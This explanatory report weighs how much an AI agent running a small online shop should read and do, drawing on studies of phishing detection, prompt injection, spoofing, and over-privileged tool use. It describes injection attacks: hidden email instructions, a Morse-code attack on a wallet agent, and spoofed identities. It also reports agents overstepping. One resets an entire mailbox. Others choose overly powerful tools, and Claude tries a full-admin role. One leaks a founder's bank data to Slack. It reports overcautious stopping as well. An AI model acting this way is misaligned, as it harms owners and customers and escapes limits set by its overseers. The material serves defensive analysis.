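- *ClawSafety* counted harmful actions that agents completed in a simulated workplace. *AgentPhishing* scored the action the agent chose and any reply it drafted.
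- Of the six models in the main *AgentPhishing* experiment, only Kimi K2.5 also appeared in *ClawSafety*.
- Both teams refined their attacks, but against different agents and by different methods.

An agent's standing instructions can matter as much as any of these. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with 10 sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under one set of instructions and 97% under another. Across all the models, those told to put security first let through 7% of the phishing emails but blocked 57% of the legitimate ones. When the instructions stressed efficiency, the models let through 55% of the phishing emails and blocked 26% of the legitimate ones.

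Comparing information helps an agent less when an attacker controls all of it, as one of Litvak's strategies again shows. The strategy was to have models rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the domain of any link. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But it caught just 30.1% when the attacker had used the same domain for the sender and the link, because the domains did match.

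Litvak calls the remaining gap "informational", because a model that sees only an email doesn't know the recipient's real relationships and projects. Litvak expects agents with more context to do at least as well as those in the test. That is plausible if the extra context is reliable records, but the study didn't test it. The effects of long conversations and familiar names in *ClawSafety* are reasons to doubt it.

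### How false alarms add up

Two measures are useful for judging any detector. Recall is the share of deceptive cases that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how common deception is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here r is recall, f is the share of honest cases that set off an alarm, and b is the base rate, the share of all cases that are deceptive.

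In Litvak's best result for GPT-4o-mini, the model caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest ones. Half the emails in the test were phishing, so about 96% of its alarms were correct. If the shop receives 1,000 messages in 25 days and 10 are deceptive, an agent with the same rates would catch about nine of them and raise about 38 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be correct. With the security-first instructions, it would again catch about nine but block 564 honest messages.

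Even 38 may be optimistic, because the links in almost all of Litvak's legitimate emails led to the sender's own domain. When Litvak tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 legitimate emails with links to other domains, it blocked 72. A shop receives many such emails, for example from suppliers who share documents through an outside service.

#### Hijacked advertising accounts

In a Meta study, *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that investigates whether an outsider has taken over a business's advertising account. Its tools let it draw on much more than a single message, including the age of the website an ad links to, the history of the Page, payment patterns, the ad creator's behavior, and the account's connections to other businesses.

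The researchers first let the agent make the decision. They then gave the decision to a separate program, which combined rules learned from experts' past decisions with a simple probability model. The agent still provided the evidence, reporting its findings to the program in fixed categories such as "suspicious", "normal" and "inconclusive".

The main test covered 397 difficult accounts. The paper's text gives the number of hijacked accounts as 60, but its results fit 50. The agent caught 46 and missed 4, which gives the reported recall of 0.92. With 60 hijacked accounts, that recall would mean catching 55.2. The table uses 50, which leaves 347 accounts that were not hijacked. The counts for human reviewers follow from their reported recall and precision.

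| Who made the decision | Hijacked accounts caught | Hijacked accounts missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 46 | 4 | 138 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| The separate program | 33 | 17 | 41 | 0.66 | 0.446 |
| Human reviewers | 26 | 24 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The agent raised three false alarms for every hijacked account it caught. The separate program removed 97 of the false alarms but missed 13 more hijacked accounts, or about one for every 7.5 false alarms avoided. The program is the better choice only if missing a hijacked account does less than about 7.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. The agent's higher recall may be worth the interruptions if an alarm only prompts the owner to check the account, but the program's higher precision is more attractive if an alarm freezes the shop's advertising in December.

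Most of the agent's false alarms, 109 of 138, came from accounts that had changed their content, language or target country. The kitchenware shop would look suspicious for the same reason if it started advertising in French to customers in Quebec. As with a supplier's new bank account, the agent can see from the history that something has changed, but an honest change can look much like a hijacking.

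The low precision doesn't mean that the agent performed worse on this sample than on the other one, where about 70% of the accounts were hijacked and its precision was 0.809. If the agent had been equally good at telling hijacked accounts from the rest in both samples, the lower base rate alone would have reduced its precision here to about 0.21.

The study doesn't show whether more evidence helped, because Palma and colleagues never restricted what the agent could see. The agent also often used little of the available evidence. Over 330 reviews, it averaged 3.6 tool calls per review, with a median of one. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers didn't test whether a stronger model or better instructions would have made a separate program unnecessary. The program's improvement over the agent was statistically significant, but its small advantage over human reviewers on an overall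 measure of accuracy was not.

### A detector that cannot act

The evidence for broad read access applies to two arrangements. In one, the agent that answers customers and pays suppliers also reads everything, so it has to judge whether a message is deceptive while being able to carry out the request in it. In the other, a separate detector reads widely but can only raise an alarm.

At the shop, a detector could compare each payment request with the supplier's past invoices, the accounts on file and recent mail. If something didn't match, the gateway would hold the payment until the owner had called the supplier. The payment agent wouldn't need to read the whole inbox. *Agentic Commerce Bench* includes a similar guard, which keeps each agent's history and checks it while the agent runs.

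A stranger could still deceive the detector, so it matters what the detector is allowed to do. If it can only hold a payment, deceiving it removes one safeguard but leaves the spending cap and the list of approved accounts in place. If its approval can release a payment above the cap, an attacker who deceives it gets the money. The detector would also have a lot of private information, so it shouldn't be able to message anyone except the owner.

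How people react to the detector also matters. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a detector that Microsoft sells to security teams. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the detector. The second saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know a detector had chosen it.

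Bono estimates that the detector let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and raised their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 77%. These figures assume that the detector makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it labels harmless. When the detector had 80% precision and recall and a higher share of the emails were malicious, analysts found malicious emails 3.1 times as fast as without it, and most of that gain came from skipping harmless emails. Only about 12% of the emails in Microsoft's original sample were malicious, so unaided analysts spent most of their time on the rest. With the less accurate detector, analysts didn't catch a clearly larger or smaller share of the malicious emails than unaided analysts did.

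The trial also found that a wrong reassurance was worse than no advice. Bono deliberately gave some malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict. The analysts were professionals whose pay depended partly on their accuracy, but those who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect.

For the shop, this favors a detector that shows the owner warnings but never labels a message safe. An owner who is used to warnings may still treat their absence as reassurance. It would also help if each warning listed the conflicting records, such as the old and new account numbers, so the owner could check them without relying on the detector's conclusion.

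### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have varied only what an agent can read and measured how often it notices deception. A study by He and colleagues came close. In some of its tasks the agent could check claims through working channels, in others the channels were unavailable, and in the hardest an accomplice of the impostor controlled them. But the impostor also knew more about the user in the harder tasks, so comparing the tasks can't isolate the effect of the agent's access.

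The experiment is feasible because researchers have already varied agents' access this way for another purpose. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) studied how an agent's knowledge of a user affects its recommendations. Its 14 conditions ranged from no information to a full profile. In some, the agent could look up the user's details with one field blocked. In others, it could open none, two, four, six, eight or all of the emails in the user's inbox. The study measured whether agents served the user's economic interests, and a similar design could measure whether they detect false requests.

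For a shop, researchers could keep the model, its instructions and its powers to act the same, and give it a realistic mixture of honest and deceptive requests. They would then change what it could read:

1. only the message;
2. the message and the earlier conversation with that sender;
3. those messages and the relevant supplier or order records;
4. everything in the inbox and the store.

Researchers would need to repeat the test with some of the records falsified. They would also need to add a condition with a lot of irrelevant text, to separate the value of useful records from the effect of a longer context. Finally, they would need to log which records the agent opened, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish an agent that lacked the evidence from one that ignored it.

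By a standard calculation, the test would need about 350 deceptive requests at each level of access to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%. *ClawSafety* used eight cases to compare conversation lengths. The results could help the owner decide how much access to give the agent. If access to supplier records improved detection but adding the whole inbox didn't improve it further, the owner could give the agent only the records.

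## How much more harm a misused agent does with broad permissions

Even an agent that checks the right records will sometimes obey the wrong person or make a mistake. The business's loss then depends largely on what the agent can do. The harm can come from compromise, spoofing, deception (which here includes prompt injection) or the agent's own mistake. A permission that determines the size of the loss in one of these cases may be irrelevant in another.

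### Compromise

If a thief copies the kitchenware shop's Shopify token, the token's scopes determine how much the shop can lose. The agent's instructions, its list of tools and the approval prompts in its app don't limit the loss, because the thief bypasses the agent. The shop's Gmail and Meta permissions matter only if the thief also gets those tokens, which is likely if they are stored in the same folder.

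If the gateway held the tokens on a separate machine, someone who took over the agent could make only the requests the gateway allowed.

A much larger business, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026 in a theft that involved one of its own AI tools. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story based on Binance's initial report, gives this sequence:

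- In June, an employee on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance later replaced the device and changed the credentials.
- In September, a software engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job that didn't exist.
- On October 20, the attacker took over the machines of two wallet developers, with the help of another hijacked computer and one of Binance's own AI tools.
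- The theft itself took place on October 29. In four minutes, the attackers emptied 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets.

Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, posted the next day, that the attacker might have used an engineer's laptop to reach internal software and submit withdrawals through it. Binance had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorize transfers. If the attacker did use the internal software, they didn't need to steal the keys, because the software could already request withdrawals. Similarly, keeping the shop owner's password secret doesn't limit a token that can issue refunds.

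Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element in the hack was the attacker's use of the victim's AI. The other steps included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and "an over-broad deployment permission". Segal considered these steps conventional and said none required a model, but didn't say that the permission belonged to the AI tool.

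According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, later said that overly broad access, granted while the company was introducing its internal AI tools, might have contributed to the theft. Binance had not yet established the final technical cause. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reported that the exchange would go back to giving employees only the information their jobs require, after loosening some permissions during the year.

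The case is reasonable evidence that broad permissions can contribute to a very large loss, but it doesn't show how much they added to this one. The attackers already controlled other computers and might have reached the wallet developers without the AI tool. A limit on how much the withdrawal system could send in a few minutes would have reduced the loss however the attackers got in, as long as they couldn't change the limit.

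Broad permissions can also add to a business's legal liability after an attack. In *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a Korean lawyer writes that connecting an entire administrator account to an AI agent for convenience can widen the damage. South Korean law requires businesses to protect the personal data they handle. In a dispute after an attack, a central question would be whether excessive permissions and weak controls had worsened the harm. Using a well-known company's AI would not excuse the business.

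### Spoofing

An impostor doesn't need to steal a token, because the agent uses its own. The loss depends on how much the agent will do for the person the impostor is imitating. If the shop's agent does whatever an email from "the owner" requests, the impostor can choose the most damaging action its permissions allow. With `read_customers` and `gmail.send`, that might be emailing out the customer list. Removing either of those permissions would prevent this, but removing the agent's permission to edit product listings would not.

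*Agents of Chaos* describes a test of how AI agents treat people other than their owners. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, memory and other tools. Each agent had email, a chat account and unrestricted use of a command line, and it could rewrite its own operating instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to break them. The weaknesses they found included vulnerability to spoofed identities, and the paper warns against treating a displayed name as proof of authority.

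In another case, the person giving orders didn't pretend to be the owner. A researcher named Natalie gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, and later pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for other ways and suggested resetting the entire email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

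Leaving out the delete tool didn't prevent the harm, because the command line gave Ash a more destructive way to attempt the same task. Permission to delete one email would have been much safer. Narrow scopes limit the loss only if the agent has no more powerful route to the same account. The shop would face a similar problem if its agent lacked the refund scope but could open a browser where the owner was logged in to Shopify.

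The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible and didn't estimate how often those failures happen. They also let several people give each agent instructions, against OpenClaw's security advice.

Reliable identity checks would make an agent less likely to be spoofed, but they would not reduce the damage when a check fails. For example, a thief who had taken over the owner's email account would pass any check of the sender's address. The shop could limit the damage by having the gateway treat every email as coming from a customer, regardless of the sender's name, and accept the owner's instructions only through a separate login.

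### Deception

A dishonest customer often asks for something the agent is supposed to do. If someone sends a photo of another person's broken mug and asks for $18 back, an agent whose only write permission is to issue refunds can lose the $18 as easily as one that can also change the shop's advertising. The loss depends on the refund permission, which the agent also needs for honest customers, and on any cap the owner has set.

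The permissions an agent doesn't need for its task start to matter when an attacker gets it to do something else. index.vn's *Hacker uses Morse code to trick Grok AI into transferring about $174,000* describes an attack on a cryptocurrency wallet connected to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The wallet had limited permissions and couldn't move funds freely until the attacker gave it a digital membership token, which unlocked full trading powers, including the ability to sign transactions. With the help of a message in Morse code, the attacker then took about $174,000.

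This account is secondhand, so its details need confirmation. If it is right, the original limit would probably have prevented the loss, but it failed because an outsider could remove it. The shop's gateway should therefore let only the owner widen the agent's permissions. Nothing a customer sends, including a gift or an invitation to join a service, should widen them.

Deception can also expose information. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes a test by the data-security company Varonis in which an OpenClaw agent fell for phishing and compromised its user's data. A spending cap does not limit this kind of loss, which depends on which records the agent can read and where it can send them.

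A deceived agent can cost the business money even when it has no power to spend. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes phishing emails containing instructions for AI assistants that software can read but people can't see. One email told an assistant that summarized email to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's bank details. The assistant needs only read access to pass this on. If the owner then changes the details, the loss depends on the owner's permissions, so narrowing the assistant's power to act would not reduce it.

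Heaton recommends checking the original message before acting on anything an assistant suggests about payments or bank details. In this example, the owner would find no visible request to change an account.

### Mistakes

In October 2026, the tech founder Shane Mac wrote that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack under his name and broken down his expenses in detail (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*). The agent apologized and, when Mac confronted it, offered to delete the message if it was still up, but by then his head of product had seen it.

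Mac had set up the agent to produce a monthly report on his personal finances, with read-only access to his accounts. According to Heaton, Mac had told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, although nobody had attacked it, the agent posted the report in a company channel called "Exec-team".

The read-only permission limited the harm, since the agent couldn't have moved Mac's money by mistake, but it didn't prevent the leak. The leak was possible because the agent could also post in the company's Slack. Mac had connected Slack to one of his agents, and all of his agents shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) similarly traces the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

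eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* explains that Grok Bot, the product Mac used, lets several bots work in parallel and exchange context. The article also says that a bot that signs in to business systems may gain access to email and customer records. Exchanging context can be useful, but an owner who checks each bot's permissions separately will underestimate what the bots can do if they share their connections.

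The kitchenware shop could have the same accident in reverse if its agent prepared a monthly report on profit margins for the owner and published it on the shop's Facebook page. The agent would need only access to the store's records and permission to post. If the gateway sent every financial report to one fixed address, the agent couldn't choose the wrong destination.

Unused permissions matter more for attacks than for mistakes, because attackers look for the most damaging permission, while mistakes tend to happen during routine work. An agent that posts on Facebook every day has many more chances to publish the wrong thing than to misuse a permission it never needs. The risk of mistakes is a stronger reason to check the agent's routine actions, particularly those that are hard to undo, than to remove unused permissions.

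### How permissions combine

Access to a mailbox is especially powerful because other services send password-reset links there. A thief whose token can only read the shop's Gmail could ask another service to reset the owner's password, then use the emailed link to log in and do far more than the token allows. If the token also let the thief move mail to the trash, the owner might never see the warning that the password had changed.

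A login code generated on the owner's phone would usually stop this attack. The owner could also have password resets sent to a separate mailbox that the agent can't read.

Stolen email can also make later impersonation more convincing. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation based on the emails of 149 people at Enron, an American energy company. Some agents played attackers who had taken over employees' accounts and sent phishing emails to colleagues. Others played the recipients, with instructions to watch for phishing.

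The researchers measured detection by AUC, which is roughly the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen phishing email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Past emails available to the attacker | AUC when writing to the account's most frequent contact |
|---|---|
| None | 0.874 |
| 1 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.731 |
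| 10 | 0.734 |
| 20 | 0.746 |

Most of the attacker's advantage came from the first few emails. This suggests that limiting the shop's agent to the last month of mail would do little to prevent convincing impersonation, although it would reduce the number of private messages a thief could steal. The sender's position also mattered. When the attacker wrote from the account of the recipient's manager's manager, the score fell to 0.463, slightly worse than guessing.

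Miao and colleagues also tested attacks from more than one account. With one hijacked account, the recipients' score was 0.734. It fell slightly, to 0.708, when a second account contributed only its old emails, and to 0.604 when the second account sent messages supporting the phishing email. Adding more accounts didn't steadily lower the score further. Glimpse, one of the three separate phishing detectors in the study, detected attacks from several accounts more easily than those from one.

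The second account therefore seems to have helped more as a way to send messages than as a source of information. For the shop, this is a reason to be careful about letting one agent send email, answer Messenger and post on Facebook. If someone hijacked that agent, a customer who received a suspicious email from the shop might check its Facebook page and find a post confirming the request. However, the recipients in the study were language models, so its scores don't predict how many real customers would believe the message.

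An owner can't easily check every combination. The 15 scopes the shop might grant form 105 pairs, and a 16th scope would add 15 more. Most pairs are harmless, and others matter only when a third condition is present, as in the lethal trifecta. It is easier to start with a few disastrous actions, such as sending out the customer list, and check which permissions would make each one possible.

### A simple estimate of yearly loss

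The shop owner could compare different sets of permissions with a simple formula:

yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The attempts are the spoofed, deceptive or hostile messages that reach the agent in a year. Suppose there are 200. All the figures in this example are invented, and real ones would vary greatly between shops.

With narrow access, the agent can read the current customer's messages and order, and issue up to $200 in refunds a day. If the owner takes two and a half days to notice a successful attack, the shop loses up to $500.

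With broad access, the agent can refund any order, spend the advertising budget and send out customer records. A successful attack costs $12,000 in refunds, $5,000 in advertising and $3,000 to deal with the leak, or $20,000 in all.

An agent with broad read access but narrow permission to act can see most of the shop's records, but it has the same refund limit as the narrow agent and can email only approved addresses. A successful attack costs $500 in refunds and an average of $1,500 for leaked information, for an average total of $2,000.

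Suppose also that 2% of attempts succeed against the narrow agent but only 1% against the other two, because they can compare each request with more records.

| Access | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 200 | 2% | $500 | $2,000 |
| Broad | 200 | 1% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Wide reading, narrow acting | 200 | 1% | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Broad access halves the number of successful attacks, from four a year to two, but the yearly loss is 20 times as high. To bring the loss down to $2,000, the extra information would have to cut an attack's chance of success from 2% to 0.05%, a fortyfold reduction. If the agent could read widely but had narrow permission to act, the chance would only have to fall to 0.5%, a fourfold reduction.

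A fortyfold reduction is possible. Changing GPT-4o-mini's instructions made an even larger difference in Litvak's tests, but the shop could also give good instructions to an agent with narrow permissions.

Broad access has a much higher expected loss, but it could still look safer to the owner. If the attempts were independent, the shop would have about a 13% chance of a year with no successful attack with broad access, compared with about 2% with narrow access. After such a year, the owner might conclude that broad access was working well.

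A yearly average also doesn't show how serious one loss can be. If the shop has $15,000 in the bank, losing $20,000 at once could close it, while losing the same amount in 40 attacks of $500 over ten years probably wouldn't.

#### Counting the extra work

Broad access may still be worthwhile if it lets the agent do enough additional work. In this example, it has to be worth at least $38,000 a year more than narrow access. If the agent replaces work that costs the shop $25 an hour, broad access would have to save another 1,520 hours a year, or about 29 hours a week, which is a lot for a shop with one owner and a part-time assistant.

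Wide reading with narrow acting has to be worth only $2,000 a year more than narrow access. At the same hourly cost, that is 80 hours a year, or about an hour and a half a week. An agent that could find messages like the courier's note about the missing apartment number might well save that much time. Broad access would have to be worth another $36,000 a year to be a better choice than wide reading with narrow acting.

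Some of an agent's work can be worth much more than the hours it saves. For example, an agent that corrects a wrong price during the December sales while the owner is asleep might prevent thousands of dollars in losses. But the owner could give the agent permission to change prices, with a limit on the size of each change, without granting the rest of the broad access.

#### Counting the extra attempts

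Reading more sources also gives attackers more ways to reach the agent. If the owner connects Facebook comments and supplier email, the number of attempts might rise from 200 to 300. With the other figures unchanged, the yearly loss would become $6,000 for wide reading with narrow acting and $60,000 for broad access. The chance that an attempt succeeds would have to fall from 1% to about 0.67% to return the losses to their previous levels.

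The source of the extra information therefore matters. Giving the agent the owner's list of supplier accounts doesn't expose it to new messages from strangers, but letting it read Facebook comments does, because anyone can write one.

Attackers may also make more attempts if they know an agent can do more. An agent that can move money is a more attractive target than one that can only suggest a reply. These extra attempts would further increase the loss from broad access, but not for every kind of attack, because someone who sends the same message to thousands of businesses may not know what any of their agents can do.

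#### What the simple comparison leaves out

A supporter of broad access could object that the estimate for narrow access leaves out the requests the agent hands back to the owner. People fall for deceptive messages too, and the owner can do anything in the shop's accounts. If the narrow agent passes 50 of the 200 attempts to the owner, who falls for 1% of them and loses $20,000 each time, the owner's mistakes add $10,000 a year. The agent would lose $1,500 on the other 150 attempts, for a total of $11,500.

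This correction is fair and makes narrow access look much more expensive, but the loss in this example is still well below the $40,000 from broad access. The difference would shrink further if the owner were tired or received too many requests to check properly. An agent with broad read access but narrow permission to act would also hand some requests back to the owner, but it could include the records that don't match.

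The formula also works better if the owner applies it separately to each way harm can occur. Seeing more records may help an agent resist spoofing and deception, but it doesn't make a stolen token less dangerous. If a thief had a 1% chance each year of stealing the token and could then do the same damage as a successful attacker in the example, the average yearly loss would rise by $5 under narrow access and $200 under broad access.

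When counting mistakes, each action the agent takes is an attempt. If it takes 10,000 actions a year and one in 5,000 goes seriously wrong, the shop will have two serious mistakes a year without any attacker. Giving the agent more information could prevent some of them, such as a promise to deliver a kettle that has sold out, but it wouldn't prevent a report from going to the wrong channel, as Mac's did.

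### Which of these figures anyone has measured

Few of the inputs have useful measurements. Businesses don't generally publish how many attempts reach their agents. Binance reported it had detected and stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, according to The Korea Times, but a large cryptocurrency exchange attracts very different attackers from a kitchenware shop. The count also leaves out attempts that Binance didn't detect.

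Researchers have measured attacks' chance of success many times, but only in tests such as *ClawSafety*, whose refined attacks are closer to those of a determined attacker who has studied the shop than to ordinary spam. The effect of wider reading on that chance is the most important input for this comparison, and it is still unknown, so the halving from 2% to 1% is a guess that favors wider reading.

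The Binance theft came to about $6.3 billion, of which the exchange said it had frozen about $2.85 billion. The attack on Grok's wallet reportedly cost about $174,000. The damage from Mac's leak has no obvious dollar value. These cases became news because they were unusually large or embarrassing, so averaging them wouldn't give a typical loss. A direct comparison would require the same incident to happen again with narrower permissions, and none of these did.

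The shop owner can estimate the damage more easily than the other inputs by looking at the shop's own accounts. The most an agent could refund depends on the orders it can access, and the most it could waste on advertising depends on the account's spending limit. The cost of a leak is harder to estimate, but the number of customer records the agent can open gives a rough idea.

The owner can also change these amounts. Besides capping refunds, the gateway could limit the agent to reading, for example, 50 customer records a day. That would be enough for an agent that answers 40 messages, and a thief would need 100 days to copy 5,000 customers' records.

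## Whether agents and people keep to narrow permissions

A refund cap protects the kitchenware shop only if the agent can't get around it and the owner doesn't remove it. Some owners might prefer to give the agent a wide choice of tools without such limits and trust it to pick the least powerful one that works. Researchers have tested how often agents do that.

### Agents with a choice of tools

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies over-privileged tool use, in which an agent chooses a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do the task. Its test, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools that could each complete it, but three of the tools have far more power than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Three tools make the change through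 the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three bypass that system, for example by writing directly to the employee database.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a notice that the service is down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

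Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the business scenarios, which include online selling and are closest to the shop's work, the rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.2% for GPT-5.2, 36.8% for Qwen3.5-397B and 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. However, there were only 76 business scenarios, so a model with a true rate of 4% could still score 0%.

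Temporary failures of ordinary tools caused much of the problem. Of the 53 scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early, it chose that tool first in 5, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on the same scenarios with the errors removed. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first.

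Online services often have brief outages. If the shop's agent gets an error while correcting one price, it may use a tool that rewrites the whole catalog when it only needed to try again. The owner can prevent this by not giving the agent that tool.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using tools with more access than they need. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, yet its over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from using only the access a legitimate task needs. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged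 use to 27.0% with little loss of general ability, but a shop owner can't retrain a commercial model.

### Telling agents how powerful each tool is

An agent may choose badly because it can't tell which tool is more powerful. Elastic least privilege, which makes permissions temporary and increasingly expensive, would show the agent a cost for each one. Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler version that enforced nothing. They added a note to each tool's description, classing the tool as reading, writing or administering and rating its power from 1 to 10.

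The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools in seven of the eight models, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same length about response times didn't help, so the extra text alone can't explain the improvement. The table shows the results for the five larger models. The instruction in the third condition told the agent to use the least power necessary and, after a failure, to retry at the same level first.

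| Model | Too early, no notes | Too early, with notes | Too early, notes and instruction | At any point, no notes | At any point, with notes | At any point, notes and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
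| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |

The last three columns are less encouraging than the first three. ToolPrivBench doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after the agent has tried every ordinary tool once, even though a second attempt with any of them would have worked. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article, it switched to a powerful tool after one error. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to the same powerful one. It retried the first tool, which worked, only when it had both the notes and the instruction. On most models, the notes alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools.

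Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks when it had no notes or instructions. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Stopping is safe, but it can leave a customer without a refund. The instruction alone raised the completion rate to 32.0%, so an owner who wants a cautious agent should also tell it to retry.

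The labels have to come from someone the owner trusts. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the numbers with random ones kept most of the benefit. This suggests that agents don't need perfect labels, but also that they may follow wrong ones. An attacker who could label a dangerous tool "1 out of 10" might make agents more likely to use it.

### Vague requests and written limits

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on email, online shopping and file tasks. In the first test, a model had to choose among 20 "skills", which are written guides that each cover one kind of task and set out what the agent may do. In the second, it received the right skill, including its written limits, and had to choose tools from a list of more than 50.

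In the first test, the models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill with more power than necessary. They failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of requests whose wording made the necessary access clear, but on 75.3% to 87.3% of those whose wording hinted at a wider job. For example, an owner who writes "sort out our discounts" when only one code is wrong is hinting at a wider job.

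In the second test, the failure rates were 45.2% to 66.6%, and at least 75% when a broader tool needed fewer details from the model. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice. The figures overstate the danger, though, because the test counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, so an unnecessary search counts the same as an unnecessary bulk deletion.

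Clear limits in the request can work much better. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave programming agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. When they stated in the request exactly what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code went beyond its task in none of the paired tests, compared with 17.1% when they left this out. The results also depended on the product running the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in products that let it carry on.

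Models also choose well when given the options. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) offered six leading models lists of permissions, each sufficient for the task. The models picked a list with no unnecessary permissions in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This is much easier than choosing among dozens of tools in the middle of a job, after something has failed.

None of the models tested on ToolPrivBench or FORTIS came out after May 2026, and stronger ones may do better. But in FORTIS, GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in every setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it.

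An agent's restraint therefore can't replace enforced limits, because it varies with the model, the wording and whether a service is down. It is still useful because the agent chooses among the actions the gateway allows. Results from *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents respect who is allowed to do what, favor a similar division, with software enforcing every refusal that a program can check and training making models better at carrying out allowed requests.

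### Why people approve almost everything

Narrow permissions lead to more approval requests, and people may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts.

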